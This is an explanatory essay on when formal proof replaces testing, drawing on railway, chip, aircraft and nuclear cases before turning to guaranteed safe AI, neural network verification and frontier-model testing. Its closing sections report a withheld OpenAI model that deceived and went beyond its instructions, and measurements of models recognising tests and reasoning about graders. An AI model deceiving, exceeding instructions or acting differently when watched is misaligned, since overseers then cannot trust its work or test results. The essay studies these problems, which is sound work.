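Robustness analysis can cover every value in a continuous range. The engineer separates the model into a known part and a block containing all the uncertain quantities, then calculates how far those quantities could move together before the aircraft became unstable. A common form of this method, μ-analysis, expresses the result as a number, μ. If the assumed range is scaled to size 1 and μ is at most 0.8, the model is stable for every combination of values up to 1.25 times that range (1/0.8). Calculating μ exactly is usually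 impractical, so engineers calculate an upper limit, which works as a certificate, and a lower limit, which can identify a dangerous combination.

European researchers tried to bring such methods into industrial use. A project from 1999 to 2002 applied five new techniques to a benchmark clearance problem, according to NLR (2004), the Dutch aerospace laboratory. A later project, COFCLUO, tested two kinds of method on a benchmark for a civil aircraft. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes both in its *Final Report Summary*. One kind could clear a whole region of flight conditions, but if it failed to clear a region, the engineers learned nothing about whether the region was safe. The other kind used an optimizer to steer ordinary simulations toward the worst case, and any violation it found was a real problem in the model.

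The certificates also required a special approximate model of the aircraft, and could give a wrong answer if the approximation was poor. The researchers did most of their modelling in the first year, but worked on these approximate models for almost the whole project. The worst-case search avoided this extra work because it used the standard nonlinear model. Grid engineers faced the same modelling burden with certificates.

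At the time, Airbus mainly used gridding and Monte Carlo methods, and it wanted either a faster way to find worst cases or a proof that covered a continuous region. According to TRIMIS's *clearance flight control laws using optimisation*, the industry could already clear its control laws, so a new method had to reduce cost and effort or give more reliable results. A grid operator with a working simulator was in much the same position.

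CORDIS calls the new techniques "very promising" and reports that Airbus intended to use some of them internally and might propose them to the authorities once it had gained confidence in them. Nobody had yet asked the authorities to accept these methods, so rejection can't have caused the slow start.

Roos, Biannic and Evain (2022) wrote that probabilistic μ-analysis, a branch of robustness analysis that estimates the probability of rare failures, had long been "hardly usable in an industrial context". The method was about 20 years old but had lacked a tool that was both reliable and fast enough, and they presented newer software meant to fill the gap. A toolchain for flight control software described in 2025 still combined gridded tests, worst-case search and Monte Carlo simulation.

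On the same aircraft, Airbus has replaced some module tests of its flight software with proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the industry's software standard, describes how a manufacturer can use such proofs in certification. An engineer can therefore prove that the computer carries out the control law exactly, and use simulation to check whether the law keeps the aircraft stable in flight. Comparing these two tasks gives better evidence for the hypothesis than comparing industries, because the manufacturer and the authorities are the same in both cases.

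### The nuclear rule of 1988

The nuclear case concerns conservative bounding calculations, not formal proofs. Both the old and the new method run a computer model of an accident. The old method uses pessimistic assumptions chosen by the regulator, while the new one tries to calculate what would really happen and how uncertain the result is. The case is still useful because it shows how a regulator weighed the drawbacks of conservative assumptions.

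If a large pipe in a reactor's cooling system breaks, the water escapes and the fuel heats up. Emergency pumps then have to flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, are badly damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), among other limits. From 1974, they had to base this calculation on a set of assumptions and formulas known as Appendix K.

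The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that later research had shown these calculations to be highly conservative. Real cladding temperatures would be much lower than calculated, so some plants were running at lower power than safety required. The NRC therefore allowed operators to use a realistic model instead, if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. It kept the limits, which include 17 percent oxidation of the cladding, according to a letter from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

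The NRC accepted the 95th percentile as a high enough probability, meaning that, given the accident and the assumed uncertainties, the calculated temperature has a 95 percent chance of being below the reported figure. The NRC acknowledged that the calculations were too complex for anyone to determine this probability by "totally rigorous mathematical methods". It asked operators to state their simplifying assumptions so that it could judge whether they were reasonable.

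Engineers later adopted a method that can support such a claim with only 59 runs of the model. They choose the uncertain inputs at random for each run and report the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent, so the highest result is at or above that percentile with 95 percent confidence, however many uncertain inputs there are. But the calculation depends on a realistic model and realistic input ranges, which engineers have to justify with experiments.

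The NRC estimated that a 5 percent increase in power would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement electricity costs. It also argued that too much conservatism could reduce safety elsewhere. With more freedom in arranging the fuel, engineers could reduce the number of neutrons hitting the reactor vessel, which make its steel brittle. One commenter objected that the only reason for the change was to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that the margins had made sense in 1974, when engineers understood the accident poorly, but had become unnecessarily large.

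The researchers also found that one of the formulas in Appendix K, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, wasn't conservative under some conditions. It overestimated how fast the fuel would lose heat, and so underestimated the cladding temperature. The NRC stopped accepting it in new models under those conditions but let plants keep it in approved ones, because other assumptions more than made up for the error. A plant would lose that permission if it later reduced the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. Bounding calculations of this kind aren't guaranteed to be sound in general, and engineers trusted the overall result only after comparing it with realistic simulations.

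Operators could keep using Appendix K, and 17 of the 21 commenters who addressed the question wanted this option to last indefinitely. A plant that gained nothing from more power had no reason to pay for a new analysis. The online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) still contained both options in 2026. The NRC has also relaxed Appendix K. In *Final Rule*, Travers (2000) asked the commissioners to approve a change to the requirement that operators assume 2 percent more power than their license allows, so that some plants could raise their output slightly.

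The NRC proposed another step in July 2026 in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Plants could change some analysis methods without prior review if they ran an acceptable program for checking their models and quantifying uncertainty. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which covers much more than accident analysis, would save $1.86 billion. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC's chairman describes the aim as removing "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), the agency expected to finish the rule in December.

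### What the four cases have in common

The table compares the conditions that engineers faced in each case.

| Condition | Metro train control | Core i7 execution cluster | Aircraft control laws | Reactor accident analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from discrete logic? | Yes, for the software | Yes | The computer is, but the aircraft isn't | No |
| Designer controls the whole model? | Software yes, brakes and train detection no | Mostly, with assumptions about neighboring circuits | No, the air's effects need measurement | No, heat transfer needs experiments |
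| Short, agreed specification? | Short safety properties | Agreed in most places, but very long | A large number of criteria | Yes, a few numerical limits |
| Cost of rejecting a safe design | Engineers' time | Engineers' time and possible delay | Redesign or limits on flying | Lost power output |
| Regulator accepts proof? | Yes, alongside other methods | No regulator involved | Yes for software; not yet asked about control laws when COFCLUO ended | Accepts prescribed conservative calculations |

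Whether proof replaced testing corresponds closely to whether engineers controlled the model, and also to how serious the consequences of a rejection were. When a proof failed at Intel, engineers refined the specification or added a missing assumption until the proof succeeded or they found a real fault in the design. When a reactor failed a conservative calculation, it had to run at lower power. This supports the earlier finding that conservatism matters most when operators use a certificate to set limits. It is hard to tell from only four cases which condition matters more, because engineers who control the whole model can usually also repair a failed proof easily.

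A specification's length probably matters less than its precision and whether people agree on it. The nuclear limits fit in a few lines, but engineers still moved away from conservative calculations. Proof succeeded for Intel's instructions even though their informal description fills two volumes. Intel's specifications took the most work where the documents were imprecise, especially for internal operations that programmers never see.

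Regulators don't explain much of the difference either. Intel adopted proof without a regulator, and the NRC kept accepting the conservative method after some plants had a reason to stop using it. There is little sign of inertia in the nuclear and railway cases. Most of the commenters who wanted to keep Appendix K cited its known conservatism, and several said that ending it would unfairly burden plants that gained nothing from a realistic analysis. RATP was building a new line, so it had no old train control system there to protect.

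Expensive failures also prompted changes, which depended on where the error was. Intel's division bug was a design error that a proof could have caught. The western American blackout of 1996 exposed errors in the grid model, so engineers improved their validation rather than turning to proof.

### Cases that break the hypothesis

The Core i7 is the clearest evidence that proof does not always replace simulation, even when engineers can compile the model directly from the design files. Intel replaced most simulation with proof only in the processor's execution cluster. The rest was also discrete logic that Intel had designed, but simulation remained the standard way to check a processor before manufacture.

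According to Kaivola and colleagues, symbolic simulation works well on self-contained circuits that take in data and produce a result a few cycles later, but less well when many circuits affect one another, because the formulas become too large and engineers have to find the right supporting properties by hand. For the execution cluster, the team could also reuse years of earlier proofs. They warn that if engineers have to solve a research problem before they can start a proof, the results will come too late to help the designers.

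They also found it hard to introduce proof gradually. If engineers add it to thorough testing, the tests find most of the bugs first and the proof seems to add little. If they prove only part of a unit, they still have to run nearly all the tests, because they rely on broad testing to reach situations that nobody thought to list. This barrier is weaker on a grid, where an operator can skip simulating a single contingency once a sound method has passed it, so it can't explain why screening spread slowly there.

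There are also exceptions where engineers rely on a proof even though part of the model comes from measurement. Flight control engineers routinely check a control law's gain margin, which is how much stronger or weaker the control response could become before the aircraft lost stability. A common requirement is 6 decibels, or roughly a factor of two. For a linear model at one flight condition, this calculation proves stability for every response strength within the margin. Engineers use it because it is quick and easy to interpret, and they repeat it across a grid of flight conditions.

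Driverless trains are a more important exception. The software needs a figure for how quickly a train can stop, which depends on the brakes and on how slippery the rails are. Engineers measure the braking and choose a rate that the train should almost always be able to achieve. At 20 meters per second, a train that brakes at 1 meter per second squared stops in 200 meters. At 0.8 meters per second squared, it needs 250 meters, so software designed for the higher rate could allow a collision without violating any property the engineers had proved. Choosing a lower rate keeps trains further apart, and operators accept the resulting loss of capacity.

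Proof can therefore work on a system that depends on the physical world if engineers can reduce the uncertain part to a few cautious numbers without making the system impractical. A metro operator can measure its own trains and exclude any that brake poorly. A grid operator depends on thousands of generators, relays and inverters that other companies own, and a number that is cautious for one fault may be unsafe for another. For example, high reactive power output from a plant helps when a fault has lowered the voltage, but adds to the danger when the voltage is already too high, as it was in Spain in 2025.

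## Formal guarantees for AI systems

A metro operator can measure how well its trains brake and use a single cautious value in a safety proof. Some AI researchers want guarantees for systems whose effects are much harder to measure, such as those that give medical advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for such guarantees, argues that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to show that the systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. It argues that tests alone can't show this, because testers can miss a dangerous failure and the system may later meet conditions that the tests left out.

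Their alternative has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A stability certificate for a grid has the same three parts as a formal guarantee for an AI system. The swing equation is the world model, keeping the generators synchronized is the specification, and a check of Lyapunov's conditions is the verifier. If the model is accurate, the specification captures what people mean by safe, and the proof is correct, the system is safe. Critics accept this logic but doubt that anyone can supply the three parts for the AI systems that matter most.

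### An accurate world model

The world model has to predict the result of any output the AI system might produce, in enough detail to tell whether that result is safe. Engineers can write such a model by hand for an aircraft controller. For systems that deal with people or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the model, perhaps as programs that experts can read and check.

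Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, about 40 percent of missions would still fail with perfect software.

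A usable model of biology is further off. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also need data on their initial state.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be incomplete and can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for 1,000 steps if the model is right, and the model has at most a 0.01 percent chance of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system stays safe is then at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. If the chance of error is 0.1 percent per step, the guarantee falls to 37 percent. The calculation is sound, but someone has to justify the error rate with real-world evidence, which is scarcest for new situations.

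They also argue that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible, because an AI system can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if it can predict the world well. This doesn't follow, because a safety proof needs a model that is right about every output the system might produce, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

The best reply from advocates of formal guarantees is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them more accurate.

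People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. If the range is wide enough, the proof is sound, but too many safe systems may fail to meet it. For example, if the proof must cover anything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer would pass.

### A specification of harm

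Grid engineers can define loss of synchronism precisely, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and that many facts about the world can affect whether a chatbot's advice does harm. Developers could use a substitute that is easier to measure, but it may stop matching what they care about once a capable system optimizes for it. For example, a system could comply with a ban on certain dangerous words by describing the same thing in other words.

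Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone attaches it to the wrong event, so a specification that only required every statement and image to be authentic wouldn't prevent all misinformation.

Supporters reply that narrower specifications would still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. Dickson assumes that a proof about DNA synthesis would have to predict how a sequence affects the human body, which one reader of his post called a straw man. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something broader, a "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is convincing against that proposal but doesn't apply to a synthesizer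 that blocks listed pathogens.

Harm is hard to specify even when only software is involved. A commenter on Dickson's post accepted that a programmer can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But it is much harder to prove that a program won't damage anything else on the internet. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone's database server, and the programmer can't rule this out in a specification without describing bugs that nobody has found.

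### A verifier that works at scale

Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" broadly. Their scale runs from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for a person to read, and they count only the top few levels as strong guarantees. Such proofs currently take a lot of specialized labor, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose training AI to do most of it. The AI would interact only with a proof checker, which would reject any mistakes. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so people wouldn't have to understand the proof or trust the AI that found it.

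Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that there are fundamental barriers to specifying and verifying safe behavior. One is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Many cases may still be easy. The solvers that engineers use on railway interlockings often solve NP-complete problems too. Steve Omohundro, who worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds in a reply to Dickson that engineers don't need a method for all software if they design their own systems to be easy to verify.

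Dickson also asks how a customer would know that a proof describes the system they are using. A chatbot's users see only messages from a distant server, so they can't tell which model is running. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that rivals with little trust in one another could check proof certificates, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the company is running the system described in the proof. Grid regulators have the same problem when the settings of a solar farm's relay differ from those in the farm's model.

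### What researchers can prove about a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, which are numbers learned during training, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The parameters describe exactly what the network calculates, so engineers don't have to estimate this part of the model.

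The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to the input doesn't change the answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, 2025) gives Szegedy's well-known example, in which a network classified an image differently after changes too small for people to notice.

To prove robustness for one image, a program lets every pixel vary within a small range and calculates limits on the network's outputs. Suppose the network scores each label and chooses the one with the highest score. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for any other label, no allowed change can alter the answer. Researchers call this bound propagation because the program carries the limits forward from layer to layer.

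The simplest version, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Suppose two units both calculate ReLU(x) for the same x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference. The units are always equal, so the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this connection, so it bounds each unit between 0 and 1 and their difference between −1 and 1. If the specification requires the output to stay below 0.4, the test rejects the network even though it meets the specification.

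A better method tracks how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the difference between the two units is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 0.5. This bound is closer to the truth, but it still doesn't prove that the output stays below 0.4.

The program can then split the problem at x = 0, a step called branching. If x is negative, both units output 0. If x is positive, both output x, and x − x = 0. The output is 0 in both branches, so the network passes.

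| Method | Calculated range of the output |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Straight-line bounds | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Straight-line bounds, split at x = 0 | exactly 0 |

Splitting can take a lot of computing, because every unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 30 such units, there could be more than a billion cases. A branch-and-bound program avoids most of them by dropping a branch as soon as its bounds prove that the property holds there. If time runs out before the program has resolved every branch, the engineer doesn't know whether the network is safe.

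### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their programs in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. Of those it solved, it proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It uses optimized straight-line bounds and branching, as in the example above.

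The problems cover a wide range of networks, most of them small.

| What the network does | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone, with a Lyapunov function for stability | 275 |
| Classifies sentences | about 4,000 |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 |
| Predicts how to run a power grid | 4,000–680,000 |
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million |

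Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are far larger. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

The number of parameters also understates the difference in difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel vary. Language models use the transformer design, which has more kinds of nonlinear calculation for a program to bound. The image transformers proposed for the competition are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

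Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but the network then becomes less accurate. One problem set uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When each color value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, one network classified 83.5 percent of the unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. For another 6.6 percent, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, classified only 57.2 percent of the unchanged images correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. AI developers who want a proof may have to accept a less accurate network, just as grid operators who rely on a conservative certificate may have to transmit less power.

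The verification programs also make mistakes. The organizers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to support a verdict of "proved" with a proof that another program can check. The organizers want to add this eventually. Without such a proof, an auditor has to trust the tool, as a grid regulator has to trust a simulator.

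*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that existing methods for verifying neural networks can't rule out faults in the software that runs them. For example, a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer rounds each number. The paper uses software verifiers to account for this rounding, but its largest test networks have only 170,000 parameters.

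Neural networks are also hard to include in larger proofs. General-purpose proof assistants, the programs mathematicians use to check proofs, weren't built for objects this large. Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the program.

### Equations for grids, but not for people

The power-grid problems in the competition show how much easier verification is when engineers have equations for the world outside the neural network. The networks predict how to run a grid for a given level of demand, and the problem setters attached the standard equations for power balance, line limits and voltages to the networks' output. A single proof can then show that, for every demand in some range, the prediction violates those limits by no more than an accepted amount. This result applies to the grid as well as the network, though it covers only steady flows,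 not the swings after a fault.

The drone problem is closer to the stability certificates that researchers offered grid operators. A program checks whether a trained Lyapunov function meets its conditions throughout part of its region. But the check uses a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion, so the proof applies to that network, and someone still has to show how closely the network matches a drone.

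The sentence problems have no such equations. The task is to recognize certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which researchers reduce to 30. They generate rewordings of the sentence, find the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them, and ask for a proof that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model. A new rewording might also fall outside the box, and nobody can list every sentence that means the same thing.

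Even a proof that a chatbot always recognizes this question wouldn't show how its answers affect the people who use it. Those effects depend on what readers already believe, whom they tell and how institutions respond. People also change their behavior as they get used to a system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars, which could invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Grid engineers agree on most of their equations, though they argue about the right numbers for an exciter or a customer's motors, but researchers have no comparable equations for how a language model affects people and institutions.

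*Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, says that formal verification has "serious scalability challenges". It adds that verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because those properties usually have no mathematical form.

More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended a conference on AI safety research in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but adds that further work may change this. Its contributors include Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main supporters and critics of the approach therefore largely agree about what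 it can do today, but disagree about how soon it could do more.

### Proofs about code

Song and colleagues think formal verification can help prove that AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model meet precise specifications. These are better targets than the model's behavior because a program's source code defines what it should do at each step, as in a metro's train control software.

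An example that Stanford published with VeriBench, a set of verification problems for AI, shows what such a proof involves. The program searches a sorted list for a number and returns its position, or "none" if it isn't there. The specification has two main parts:

- If the program returns a position, the number is at that position.
- If the list is sorted and contains the number, the program returns a position.

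Both parts are necessary, because a program that always returned "none" would meet the first requirement by never returning a wrong position. The proof covers lists of every length, while the unit tests shown with the example check only a few cases on a list of five numbers. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the list is sorted, so the calling code has to ensure that.

Developers are starting to combine AI coding with such proofs. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* introduces instructions that let AI coding agents choose and run more than 60 existing verification programs. Emergence AI has built an agent that writes Python programs and supplies a machine-checked certificate for each component it has verified. The company reports a score of 94.4 percent on HumanEval, a common set of programming problems, compared with 77 percent for the closest earlier system. That system uses a different underlying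 model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent's design helped. HumanEval measures whether programs pass tests, so the score also doesn't show how much of the code has a proof.

Proofs could also protect the infrastructure around a model. An engineer might prove that the software around an AI agent will block it from sending a file outside the company without approval. The engineer doesn't need to model the agent, only to assume that it might attempt anything. This cautious assumption is practical because the agent can still do most of its work when unapproved transfers are blocked.

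*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. They ranked research on generating secure code fifth in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. One co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and discloses that the recommendation on formal verification fits its products.

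Verified code has limits even as a security measure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Verification also doesn't stop someone with permission to approve transfers from approving a harmful one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to build verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety. A company could prove that its servers are secure and still run a model that gives users dangerous advice.

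### Which parts cheaper proofs would help

In his 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and he said the company Harmonic seemed to be making rapid progress. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, and a computer checked its proofs. Olympiad problems have little to do with software, but if AI can find proofs that difficult, many routine proofs about software should take much less work.

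AI is also making verification tools easier to build. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. The organizers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, but they often don't know the right answer, so they can miss a false claim of proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

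Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the modelling problem, however. For example, the standard equations of fluid flow treat water as a continuous substance, but water consists of molecules, so the equations stop describing it at very small scales. Engineers need measurements to find out where the equations apply, because a proof only establishes what they imply.

AI can probably make specifications easier to write, though not as quickly as it is making proofs easier to find. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two versions conflict. In the list-searching example, an AI system could show that the first requirement alone would accept a program that always returned "none". The programmer would see the problem immediately, because everyone agrees on what a search should do. AI could also find a case where two specifications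 of harmful medical advice give different answers, but people would still have to decide which answer was right.

Validating a model depends even more on information that AI can't get by reasoning. After the 1996 blackout in western North America, engineers spent months adjusting their grid model to match recordings. AI might shorten that work to days by trying many corrections at once, but it couldn't have replaced the recordings or worked out from equations alone which stabilizers were out of service. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs while modelling and specification remained difficult, and progress since then is consistent with this.

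### ARIA and the electricity grid

Dalrymple has also pursued these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that he directed. Under the original plan, AI would help experts build world models and specifications, then produce solutions with proofs that a separate checker could verify. ARIA's suggested applications included balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

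Such a system might propose a schedule for the grid's power plants, along with a proof that the schedule keeps flows and voltages within limits. The checker would examine only the schedule and its proof, so it wouldn't need to verify the AI itself, which could have a trillion parameters. If the checker rejected a safe schedule, the operator could ask for another or fall back on its usual method. The checker's conservatism would then reduce the savings from better scheduling, but it wouldn't make the grid less secure.

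A power grid is a favorable case for guaranteed safe AI because engineers already have equations and agreed limits. But the world model would still need accurate data on relays, inverter software and plants that other companies own. On April 28, 2025, a checker whose model had Spain's power plants following the voltage rules could have approved a schedule that would have ended in a blackout on the real grid.

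## Testing AI systems and regulating by test results

Nobody can yet prove how a frontier model will behave, so at the end of 2026 developers assure these models mostly by testing them. A pass covers only the cases tested, just as a grid simulation covers only the contingencies on the operator's list. Unlike grid engineers, AI testers can't tell in advance which cases are the most severe, and they may be testing a system that recognizes the test and behaves differently during it.

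### How developers test a frontier model

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone directs it to. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded from such evaluations that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The result meant that OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards before it could release Astra.

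An alignment evaluation measures how a model behaves when it has a choice, such as whether it lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately puts the model under stress. This kind of search for failures is often called red-teaming, whether people or other AI systems do it.

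Developers combine tests with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes confining models to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, monitoring them closely when employees use them, and adding protections against misuse when the public gets access.

### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without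 human help, the kind of work where failing to check back does the most damage.

OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell, so its alignment tests clearly influence its decisions. The case also shows that tests are best at proving that a failure is possible. One confirmed deception proves that a model can deceive, without any statistics. The worst-case searches in aircraft clearance had the same strength.

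A pass after retraining would be harder to interpret. Suppose a flawed model has a 5 percent chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If a developer retrains it ten times without fixing the flaw and tests each version, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40 percent. Retraining on the test cases themselves could raise that chance much more.

OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Canceling a release doesn't determine what employees may do with the model. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

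### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

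| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test doesn't show that it is.

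The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Ten rewordings of one question aren't ten independent trials. A thousand questions written by testers may be independent, but they come in different proportions from the questions users ask and leave some of those out.

A contingency list has the same defect, so a grid engineer whose grid passes 9,000 contingencies doesn't conclude that it fails in fewer than 1 in 3,000 disturbances. The list is useful because engineers can rank many faults by severity, so passing a severe case gives them good grounds to expect a pass in a milder one. AI testers have no such ordering. A model may refuse a blunt request for help with a crime but agree to a politer version, and the next model may easily handle a prompt that the last one failed.

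Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that hand-picked tests can mislead. OpenAI regularly tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would.

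As an alternative, they replayed ordinary use. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases. Even so, it represents only part of real use, because the sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly.

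### Models that recognize a test

The grid analogy is weakest here, because a generator's rotor responds to forces the same way whether or not an engineer is studying it. A better comparison is the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold until 2015, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road, and more laboratory tests would not have exposed it.

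Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues measured this in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade its work.

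| Source of the conversation | Copy classified it as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

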